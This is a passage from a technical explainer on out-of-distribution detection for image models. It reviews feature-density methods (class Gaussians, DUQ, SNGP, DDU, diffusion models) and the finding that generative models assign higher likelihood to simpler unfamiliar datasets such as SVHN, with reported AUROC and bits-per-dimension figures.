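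For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the pair where fine-tuning once mattered most, better pretraining can now provide much of the same benefit. ReSCOPED with the large frozen DINOv3 reached an AUROC of 94.3%, almost matching the 94.42% of Ren and colleagues' fine-tuned transformer.

### If pretraining included the unfamiliar classes

*Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) reports that DINOv3 was pretrained on about 1.7 billion images. Such a collection probably includes most of the objects that benchmarks present as unfamiliar. One could object that these benchmarks therefore don't test the detector on anything new, and that its good results reflect a kind of leakage.

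Miyai and colleagues studied this situation directly. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, with or without labels, and trained only a linear classification layer on a different familiar dataset. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet classes absent from that dataset. The images themselves were not in the pretraining data, but others of the same classes were. With Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes, as the familiar data, the AUROCs were:

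| Pretraining of the ResNet-50 | Largest softmax probability | Nearest-neighbor distance |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 93.6% | 99.9% |
| BYOL, without labels | 87.0% | 99.9% |
| SwAV, without labels | 83.1% | 99.9% |
| MoCo v2, without labels | 68.7% | 99.8% |

The linear layer has to assign a picture of a dog to one of the 101 dishes, and the softmax probability can be high even when no food photographs are nearby. The nearest-neighbor distance detects the dog because it measures how far the dog's feature is from those of the food photographs. Miyai and colleagues also report AUROCs of practically 100% with CIFAR as the familiar data, but the enlarged CIFAR pictures are blurry and the ImageNet photographs are sharp, which may make the task too easy. Barkley and colleagues avoid this problem in their CIFAR tests by reducing all images to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging them.

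These results suggest a reply to the objection. "Unfamiliar" means unlike the detector's reference set, the examples used to compute its stored features or its mean and covariance. For a food classifier, a dog is unfamiliar even if the pretraining data contained many dogs. Pretraining on dogs can even help by teaching the network to give dogs and dishes different features.

The reply settles the definition but doesn't fully answer the objection. If a benchmark's unfamiliar classes were common in pretraining, its AUROC may not predict performance on a new kind of sensor or a rare disease that nothing in the network's training required it to distinguish. The tissue results in *ReMaD* are mildly reassuring, although a model's failure to match images to class names does not prove that similar images were absent from its pretraining. A builder who expects truly novel inputs should include some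 from a specialized source in the tests.

### Freezing, layers and pooling

For natural photographs, a large frozen self-supervised model is a sensible starting point. It needs no labels, and *DINOv3* (2025) points out that one pass through a frozen network can support several tasks at once, which saves computation. Freezing also keeps stored features valid when the builder adds new familiar data. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* freezes the smallest DINOv3 transformer, with 21 million parameters, partly because later weight updates could make the system forget earlier products.

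Fine-tuning is more attractive when the familiar images look very different from photographs, when only an older or smaller pretrained network is available, or when the classifier needs the extra accuracy. In the last case, the builder can fine-tune one copy for classification and keep a frozen copy for detection, but then has to run both. If one network does both jobs, the builder needs to refit the detector after fine-tuning because all the features will have changed.

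The best layer depends on what makes an input unfamiliar. The last feature layer is the usual choice for detecting a new class of object. In a contrastive network, this is the layer before the projection head, a small extra network used only for the contrastive loss. Salhab and colleagues remove this head and use its 2,048 inputs instead of its 128 outputs. Middle layers often retain more of the local detail needed to detect small defects. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines layers 3 to 10 of a 12-layer transformer for industrial inspection. However, *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* uses the final layer for a similar task, so middle and final layers are worth comparing.

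A vision transformer outputs one vector per patch, plus a "CLS" vector that gathers information from the whole image. Oh and colleagues use the CLS vector for detection, and Zhao and colleagues found that it worked better than an average of the patches for choosing an expert. Both the CLS vector and the average can represent a whole object or scene, but they may miss a small defect. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16. If a scratch shifts one patch's feature by 10 units and leaves the others unchanged, the average moves by only about 0.05. Scoring the patches separately and keeping the largest distance, as PatchCore does, preserves the full shift.

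## Fitting a more flexible density to the features

A shared covariance matrix gives every class the same elliptical shape. This is too crude when class variances still differ a lot after normalization, when the features have heavy tails, or when a class contains separate groups. For example, a "train" class may include steam engines and subway cars, and its mean may fall in the empty space between the two groups. More flexible densities can fit such shapes, but they need more data, and a better fit to familiar features does not guarantee better detection.

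### One covariance per class

The smallest change is to estimate a separate covariance S_c for each class. The score is then the negative log density of a mixture with one Gaussian per class. When the classes are equally common and one of them dominates the mixture at z, this is, up to a constant,

½ D_c² + ½ log det S_c

where D_c² now uses the class's own covariance. The second term grows with the volume of the class's ellipse. With a shared covariance it is the same for every class and has no effect on the ranking.

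The volume term can be large. Suppose there are 512 features, and class B has a standard deviation 10% larger than class A in every direction. The term is then 512 × ln 1.1, or about 49, higher for B. For familiar inputs, half the squared distance averages 256 with a standard deviation of 16, so ordinary members of B score about three standard deviations higher than ordinary members of A. Shifting a member of A by 8 units makes it unfamiliar but adds only about 32 to its score. It then scores about 288, while an ordinary member of B scores about 305, so the detector treats the ordinary member of B as less familiar even though both densities are exactly right.

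Without the volume term, ordinary members of both classes score 256 and the shifted input scores 288, which distinguishes it from them. However, the score is no longer a density, and wide classes accept inputs from a larger region.

Builders can also fit a Gaussian mixture with several components per class, or fit one without labels to find groups in the features. Either would handle the steam engines and subway cars. But each component then has fewer examples for estimating its mean and covariance, so builders often use diagonal covariances, which ignore correlations between features.

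### Feature collapse and spectral normalization

A more flexible density does not help if feature collapse has given different inputs the same feature. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which named this problem, illustrates it with two input values, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it may give (1, 1000) the same feature as (1, 0). The training labels cannot determine whether the detector should flag the value 1000. It should if x₂ is a medical measurement, but not if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet.

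One remedy is to limit how much the network h can shrink or stretch the distance between any two inputs:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

This is called a bi-Lipschitz condition. A positive L₁ prevents collapse, and L₂ stops tiny changes in the input from moving the feature far.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) enforces the condition using residual connections, which add each block's input x to its output g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most α, where α < 1, two inputs that are 1 apart leave the block between 1 − α and 1 + α apart. After ten blocks with α = 0.1, the distance is between 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5, it could be between 0.001 and 58, which hardly rules out collapse in practice.

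Spectral normalization keeps α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. After each training step, the procedure estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit, scales the whole matrix down. With a limit of 0.9, the matrix diag(3, 0.5) becomes diag(0.9, 0.15). Without residual connections, this would only prevent stretching, and a layer could still map every input to the same output.

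Real networks don't fully satisfy the condition. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, can also stretch distances, and *SNGP*, Liu and colleagues' detector, leaves it unconstrained. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) extends the limit to batch normalization layers. More fundamentally, a CIFAR image has 3,072 values, while its feature may have only 512. A continuous map that loses this many dimensions must give some different inputs the same feature, so no positive L₁ can hold for every possible image. Liu and colleagues want to preserve meaningful differences between realistic images, not pixel distances in general. But spectral normalization controls only ordinary Euclidean distances, so whether it preserves the meaningful ones has to be tested.

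### DUQ: distances to learned class centers

van Amersfoort and colleagues' detector, DUQ, replaces the softmax layer with a learned center e_c for each class. It computes

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the length of the center and σ sets the scale. With σ = 0.1, an average squared difference of 0.01 per component gives K_c = 0.61, and 0.1 gives 0.007. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and treats the input as unfamiliar if even that value is low.

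DUQ uses a penalty that pushes the length of the gradient of ΣK_c with respect to the input toward 1, instead of spectral normalization. Penalizing only large gradients did not help in a two-dimensional test. van Amersfoort and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why the two-sided penalty works, because it leaves directions perpendicular to the gradient unconstrained.

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the penalty raised AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%. An ordinary softmax network reached 90.6%, and an ensemble of five reached 93.3%. The penalty also lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and made each training epoch take almost four times as long. Its benefit was much smaller when the familiar inputs were clothing images and the unfamiliar ones were handwritten digits. The best setting raised AUROC from 94.8% to 95.5%, and strong penalties lowered it to about 93%.

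For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the penalty's weight without using unfamiliar data. They picked the weight for which the model's uncertainty best identified its mistakes on familiar validation images.

DUQ has been hard to train on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 version did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. Spectral normalization made training possible, but training was still less stable than for DDU. Liu and colleagues suggest that the penalty causes trouble because forcing the gradient to length 1 in a residual block x + g(x) can push g toward zero, so that the block learns nothing.

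### SNGP: a variance that grows with distance

SNGP combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian-process output layer. A Gaussian process gives each logit a variance that depends on the similarity exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) between the new feature and the training features. To avoid comparing every pair of training inputs, SNGP passes each feature through 1,024 fixed random cosine functions. The inner products of the resulting vectors φ approximate the similarities, and the variance for one class is

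φᵀMφ, with M⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the class probability for training input i. Suppose 100 training inputs share one feature and all have pᵢ = 0.9. The weights add up to 9, and the variance at similarity k is 1 − 0.9k². It is 0.10 at that feature, 0.67 at distance 1 and practically 1 at distance 3. Far from the training features, the logits also approach zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

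Liu and colleagues prove that equal probabilities are the best prediction for unfamiliar inputs if one plans for the worst possible labels. In the journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that this can be too cautious. For example, a pickup truck is unfamiliar to a CIFAR-10 classifier but still resembles its truck class.

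The 2020 experiments used AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. They also tested each part of SNGP separately:

| Network | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 78.1% | 83.5% | 88.2% | 74.5% |
| Spectral normalization only | 97.4% | 85.9% | 87.9% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian process only | 97.6% | 88.7% | 87.6% | 74.6% |
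| SNGP | 99.0% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 80.1% |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.4% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 78.0% |

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, neither the distance-based output layer nor the distance-preserving features helped alone, but together they raised AUPR by four to six points. This is good evidence that the two depend on each other. SNGP also needed only one pass through the network, so it was about six times faster than the ensemble.

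### DDU: class Gaussians fitted after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether these special output layers were necessary. Their detector, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits one mean and one full covariance to the features of each class. The score is the negative log density of the resulting mixture. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROCs were:

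| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble. SNGP did no better than softmax entropy on SVHN, although Liu and colleagues had found a large gain there. The two studies used different measures and computed SNGP's uncertainty differently, so the size of SNGP's advantage seems to depend on these choices.

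DDU uses feature density to detect unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy to detect ambiguous ones. A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is ambiguous but familiar, so its softmax entropy should be high and its feature density normal. DUQ can fail to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones because an ambiguous input's features lie between two class centers, far from both. Mukhoti and colleagues tested the distinction by using a model to select digits for labeling from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by feature density led to 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while selecting by softmax entropy never led to much more than 50%.

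It is less clear how much of DDU's success comes from spectral normalization. Feature density worked poorly on VGG-16, but that network also lacks residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues concede that residual connections alone may make features more sensitive to changes in the input.

Later work keeps the basic method but tries to relax its requirements. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) adds DDU's feature density to another kind of uncertainty estimate. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) aims to avoid collapse without residual layers, and *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's penalty with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction. DUQ and DDU are both available in the software library *probly* (2026).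 *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, repeats a 2022 warning that the reliability of all these detectors depends on the architecture and training choices.

### Why class Gaussians are difficult on ImageNet

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU with ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-O as the unfamiliar data. AUROC was 59.4% with a ResNet-50 and 63.2% with a wider network, compared with about 50.5% for softmax entropy. These results are weak even for ImageNet-O, which is a hard test because its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 classifies confidently. *Mahalanobis++* reports that nobody has yet made Gaussian mixtures work as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale. It doesn't explain why, but the amount of data is a plausible cause.

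ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. With 1,024 features, that is too few to estimate a separate covariance for each class accurately. A familiar input outside the training set has an expected squared distance of about 5,160 instead of 1,024, and the separation between familiar and shifted inputs shrinks to less than half. With a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the class covariances have no inverse. A shared covariance uses all 1.28 million images and has neither problem.

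Even unlimited data would not solve two other problems. The volume terms of 1,000 classes can differ enough to outweigh the distances, and a builder who adds the detector after training cannot retrain the network with spectral normalization if its features have collapsed. A sensible compromise is to mix each class covariance with the shared one, (1 − α)S_c + αS, or to keep fewer feature directions before fitting. The builder still has to test the result, because in at least one experiment a covariance that fit familiar features worse detected unfamiliar inputs better.

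### Flows and diffusion models

A normalizing flow can fit features that a few ellipses would describe poorly. It is an invertible network that maps the features to a standard Gaussian, and its likelihood accounts for how much the mapping stretches the space. Mukhoti and colleagues thought that flows might estimate density better, but chose class Gaussians because they are much simpler and already beat more complex detectors. Little comparative evidence supports using flows on features. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a flow-based detector from 2024 but object that its evaluation omits the leading methods on OpenOOD, a shared benchmark.

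Järve and colleagues themselves used a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise added to its training data. They took ResNet-18 classifiers from OpenOOD, standardized their 512 features, and trained a diffusion model on those features for 2,000 epochs. To compute a density, the detector follows a deterministic path from the feature to the noise distribution. The log density of the feature is the log density at the endpoint plus the total change in volume along the way. They tested both this full likelihood and the endpoint density alone, with these AUROCs:

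| Familiar / unfamiliar | Nearest neighbors | Full likelihood | Endpoint density | Diagonal Gaussian | Diagonal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / near | 90.6% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 69.2% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10 / far | 93.0% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 75.4% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-100 / near | 80.2% | 76.2% | 75.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-100 / far | 82.4% | 79.4% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-200 / near | 81.6% | 52.2% | 59.1% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
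| ImageNet-200 / far | 93.2% | 63.8% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 65.8% |

Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators generally detect unfamiliar inputs better, with ImageNet-200 as the exception. Their simpler baselines don't support this. A mixture of 20 to 50 Gaussians can fit anything that a single Gaussian can, but it was worse at detection in five of the six settings. The diagonal baselines are also weak comparisons because they ignore correlations. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses full covariances, beat the full likelihood in all six settings. Training the diffusion model took about 200 minutes on a GPU for each CIFAR dataset, while fitting the single Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

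A third score did much better on ImageNet-200, with 80.9% on near inputs and 85.7% on far ones. It compares how well the diffusion model predicts noise when conditioned on each of the classifier's five most likely classes. This score is not a density, and it depends on the classifier's choice of classes.

### Are pixels to blame?

Järve and colleagues ran the 2025 experiment to find out why likelihoods from generative models often fail on images. They suspected that the problem was pixel space, not density estimation itself. They prove that ranking inputs by the density of familiar data gives the best possible AUROC if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space. But density depends on the coordinates, since stretching a region tenfold in one direction lowers its density tenfold. Unfamiliar inputs may therefore be evenly spread in one space and tightly clustered in another.

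The CIFAR-10 results support their suspicion. The full likelihood detected SVHN with an AUROC of 93.3%, although pixel likelihoods are known to fail on this pair. On ImageNet-200, however, its AUROC against NINCO was 50.8%, which is practically chance. Even a diagonal Gaussian on the same features did much better on near inputs, so the features were not the main obstacle there. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small or needed more training. On CIFAR-100, familiar test images had lower likelihoods than training images, which points to overfitting. Moving from pixels to features can thus remove one cause of failure, but detection can still fail if the density is poorly fitted.

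The experiment also did not include a diffusion model trained on pixels, and its ResNet-18 feature extractor was trained with class labels. Some of the improvement over earlier pixel models may therefore come from the labels. Training the same kind of diffusion model on pixels, label-free features and classifier features would separate the effects of the diffusion model, the feature space and the labels.

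## Scoring inputs by the likelihood of a generative model

A builder can also follow Bishop's older plan and fit a density to the raw inputs instead of a classifier's features, rejecting any new input whose likelihood is too low. A generative model trained this way has to model every pixel, while a classifier can ignore parts of an image. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a workshop panel was still suggesting this approach in 2017. By then, generative models had become good enough to try it on photographs.

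### How three kinds of model compute a likelihood

**Autoregressive models.** A model such as PixelCNN goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each color value from the earlier ones. The likelihood of an image with D values is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

If an image has only three values and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn, its likelihood is their product, 1/64. Generating an image is slow because the model has to produce the values one at a time. Scoring an existing image takes only one pass through the network because all the values are already known.

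**Normalizing flows.** Applied to pixels instead of features, a flow f turns an image x into a vector z of the same length. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact log-likelihood, where p_z is the standard Gaussian density:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, often called the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches space. If f doubles the volume of a small region around x, that region maps to one twice as large under the Gaussian, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

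For an image with thousands of values, a general determinant would be expensive to compute. Flows such as Glow, published in 2018, therefore use coupling layers. Such a layer copies half of the values, u, and uses them to compute a scale s(u) and a shift t(u) for the other half, v:

v → v · exp(s(u)) + t(u)

The layer is easy to invert because it leaves u unchanged, so we can use u to recompute the scale and shift. Its log-determinant is the sum of the entries of s(u). Suppose the input is (1, 3), and the first value gives s = ln 2 and t = −5. The output is then (1, 2 × 3 − 5) = (1, 1). The Gaussian density there is 0.0585, and the layer doubles volume, so the likelihood of the input is 2 × 0.0585 = 0.117.

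**Variational autoencoders.** A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes each image by a hidden code z. Its decoder gives the probability of an image for each code, and the likelihood is the average of this probability over all codes. That average is too expensive to compute exactly, so an encoder proposes a distribution q(z | x) of codes that might have produced x. This gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

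The first term is high if the decoder reconstructs the image well from the encoder's codes. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that grows as those codes depart from the model's overall distribution of codes, p(z). The bound can be well below the true likelihood if the encoder produces poor codes. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) uses a tighter version computed from 16 sampled codes per image.

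Nalisnick and colleagues left out generative adversarial networks, which were also popular at the time, because the likelihood of an image under these models is hard to compute.

### Bits per dimension

Larger images have more factors in their likelihood, so the raw numbers are hard to compare. The usual unit is bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

The three-value image with likelihood 1/64 needs 6 bits in total, or 2 bits per dimension. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) explains this unit as the number of bits a compression program based on the model would need for each color value. An uncompressed value takes 8 bits. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood.

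Flows need an extra step because they give a density rather than a probability. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a flow could raise its density without limit by placing an ever narrower spike on each one. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes the standard remedy of adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every value. The resulting log density is closely related to the log probability of a discrete model, so flows and autoregressive models can be compared on the same scale. If the builder also divides the values by 256, as is common, they must add 8 bits per dimension to the result. A model that spreads its density evenly over all images then gets exactly 8 bits per dimension, the correct value.

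### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on FashionMNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of clothing. They then scored images from another dataset of the same size. For FashionMNIST, these were the handwritten digits of MNIST. The average bits per dimension were:

| Glow trained on | Training images | Held-out familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
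|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images were more likely than the familiar ones by over one bit per dimension. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the difference was 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image, which makes a typical house number roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times as likely as a typical held-out photograph. A compression program based on this model would need about 1,330 bytes for a picture of the kind it was trained on and only about 917 for a house number.

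Held-out photographs scored almost the same as training photographs, so overfitting can't explain this. A few odd images didn't distort the averages either, because the whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upward. The model was smaller than the original Glow, but its 3.46 bits on CIFAR-10 were close to the original's 3.35.

A Glow model trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension on held-out images of house numbers, better than the CIFAR-10 model's 2.389 (lower is better). The expected order therefore holds when two models score the same images, but not when one model scores two kinds of images, as a likelihood detector does.

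The reversal also appeared with other training data. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the faces. One trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An older flow showed the same reversal, as did a PixelCNN and a VAE on the two pairs in the table.

Nalisnick and colleagues tried several changes to the model or its training:

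- Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN was ahead of CIFAR-10 throughout.
- Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged.
- Making the volume term the same for every image did not remove the reversal. In the ordinary Glow, this term was what put SVHN ahead, since the Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

### Swapped datasets and blank images

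The reversal disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN assigns CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigns FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. A likelihood detector trained on SVHN's house numbers would therefore probably reject CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but one trained on CIFAR-10 would accept house numbers. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that the simpler dataset has the higher likelihood whichever of the two the model is trained on.

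Nalisnick and colleagues measured the highest likelihoods on the simplest possible images, those of a single uniform color. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniformly gray image needed only 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for real photographs. Under the FashionMNIST model, an all-black image needed 0.339. Earlier work on generative models had also noticed this effect. In practice, a detector could rate a blank frame from a broken camera as the most familiar input it had received.

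Random pixels gave the opposite result, scoring 15.773 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 8.686 under the FashionMNIST model. Both scores are worse than the 8 bits per dimension of an uncompressed image. Someone who tested the detector only on random noise would conclude that it worked perfectly.

### Independent results, and pairs without a reversal

Two other groups reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal at about the same time. Choi and colleagues used Glow, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Both tested a wider range of unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and negative log-likelihood as the score, the AUROCs were:

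| Unfamiliar images | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 turned upside down | 50.6% | – |
| Textures | – | 69.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | – | 74.8% |
| LSUN (scenes) | – | 76.4% |
| CelebA | 75.6% | – |
| ImageNet, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels | 93.8% | – |
| Noise with two possible values | – | 44.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% |

SVHN is the only photographic dataset here with a clear reversal, with results far below 50% for both models. Likelihood did better than chance on scenes, faces and textures, but not well enough for a useful detector. It was close to chance on CIFAR-100 and on upside-down CIFAR-10 pictures. On the upside-down pictures, the classifier-based ODIN reached 84.2%.

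ImageNet shows the same asymmetry as SVHN. Choi and colleagues' model, trained on CIFAR-10, detected ImageNet pictures well, but Nalisnick and colleagues' model, trained on ImageNet, gave CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood than ImageNet pictures.

The grayscale results depend more on the model. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 42.3% on MNIST, a mild reversal. The same VAE reached 92.0% on NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. When they trained a VAE on MNIST instead, it separated FashionMNIST from MNIST perfectly.

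Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, later repeated the comparison with their own PixelCNN. Its bits per dimension were:

| Trained on | Held-out familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | SVHN 2.13, CelebA 3.33 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.78 | MNIST 1.50, KMNIST 2.48 |

KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. This model fits CIFAR-10 considerably better than the 2018 Glow did (3.12 bits instead of 3.464), yet it still rates SVHN as more likely than CIFAR-10, by about one bit. A better fit to the familiar data evidently did not remove the reversal. The model again correctly rates CelebA as less likely than CIFAR-10, but by only 0.21 bits.

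Sometimes the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) found that a Glow trained on CelebA gave faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 almost the same distribution of likelihoods. The same happened when a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST was tested on NotMNIST, which the VAE had detected easily. For a detector that uses only likelihood, such an overlap is worse than a consistent reversal, because no threshold or change of sign can separate the two groups.

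Scoring inputs by likelihood can work reasonably well outside images. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE on normal credit card transactions and used it to detect fraudulent ones. Its AUROC was 94.6%, compared with 99.1% for a classifier trained on examples of fraud. The classifier had an advantage because it was tested on the same kind of fraud it was trained on.

### What the reversal means for a detector

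For some pairs of datasets, a model trained on one gives nearly every image from the other a higher likelihood than held-out images from the first. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would therefore accept almost all of the unfamiliar ones. Treating high likelihood as the sign of an unfamiliar image would not solve this. It would raise the AUROC of Choi and colleagues' Glow model on SVHN from 7.5% to 92.5%, but lower it from 93.8% to 6.2% on ImageNet and from 100% to zero on Gaussian noise.

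The models had still learned a good deal about their training data. The small Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues generated good samples, and they stress in their 2019 paper that sampling from the CIFAR-10 model never produced anything resembling a house number. Their FashionMNIST model never produced an all-black image either, although such an image had the highest likelihood of any they tested.

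## Why generative models can rate unfamiliar data as more likely

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training photographs, yet it never generates a house number. Any explanation of the reversal has to account for both facts. Researchers have offered several explanations, most of which are compatible. They mainly disagree about whether a perfect model of the photographs would also show the reversal.

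### High density where samples never fall

The probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density, and in a space with thousands of dimensions there is very little volume near any single point. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR picture, the log density at a point x is ‖x‖²/2 lower than at the center. The squared length of a random sample averages 3,072, so the log density at the center is 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample, or 0.72 bits per dimension. But samples lie about 55.4 units from the center, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and fewer than one in a trillion comes within 50 units.

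Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 that something similar happens in deep generative models. They use the idea of a typical set, which contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the average for the model's own samples. That average is the model's entropy H, so the condition is

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for a small margin ε. For the standard Gaussian, it becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell of radius √d. If the Gaussian is centered on a plain gray picture, that picture is the most likely one of all, but no sample ever resembles it.

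This removes the apparent contradiction between the two facts, but it doesn't explain why house numbers in particular get a high density. A Gaussian also can't account for the size of the effect. Whatever its covariance, its peak log density is 0.72 bits per dimension above the average for its samples, while Glow assigned SVHN a log-likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10. The house numbers also don't sit near the center of the Gaussian that Glow maps its data to. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested groups of 25 pictures by how far their codes lay from the shell, they flagged only 35% of the SVHN groups, while comparing likelihoods with the training average flagged all of them.

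### Simple data need fewer bits

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the reversal with a standard identity. If data come from a distribution Q, the average number of bits they need under a model is

average bits = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ model)

The entropy H(Q) is the smallest average negative log-likelihood that any model could achieve on data from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is how much higher this model's average is. Suppose simple unfamiliar pictures have an entropy of 1.5 bits per dimension and a divergence of 1.0, while the familiar photographs have an entropy of 3.0 and a divergence of 0.3. The model fits the photographs much better, but their total is 3.3 bits and the simple pictures' total is only 2.5, so the model rates the simple pictures as more likely on average. Training can reduce the divergence for the photographs, but it can't change their entropy.

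The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on SVHN encodes held-out house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, so the entropy of these images is at most about 2.057 bits per dimension. Their CIFAR-10 model encodes the same images at 2.389 bits per dimension. At least 0.33 bits of that must be divergence, or about 1,000 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model is therefore a very poor model of house numbers, even though it gives them a high likelihood.

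The entropy of CIFAR-10 is harder to determine. The best model in the comparisons above needed 3.12 bits, but the true entropy could be well below that. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that CIFAR-10 has the higher entropy because its pictures are more complex. They did not measure the two terms, and point out that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

The identity concerns averages, but a detector scores one picture at a time. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem extend the result to individual pairs of pictures with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. If the likelihood gap between an unfamiliar and a familiar picture has mean μ and standard deviation s, the model rates the unfamiliar picture as more likely in at least 1 − s²/μ² of pairs. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 averages about 3,300 bits. If its standard deviation were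 1,000 bits (an invented figure), the unfamiliar picture would be rated more likely in at least about 91% of pairs.

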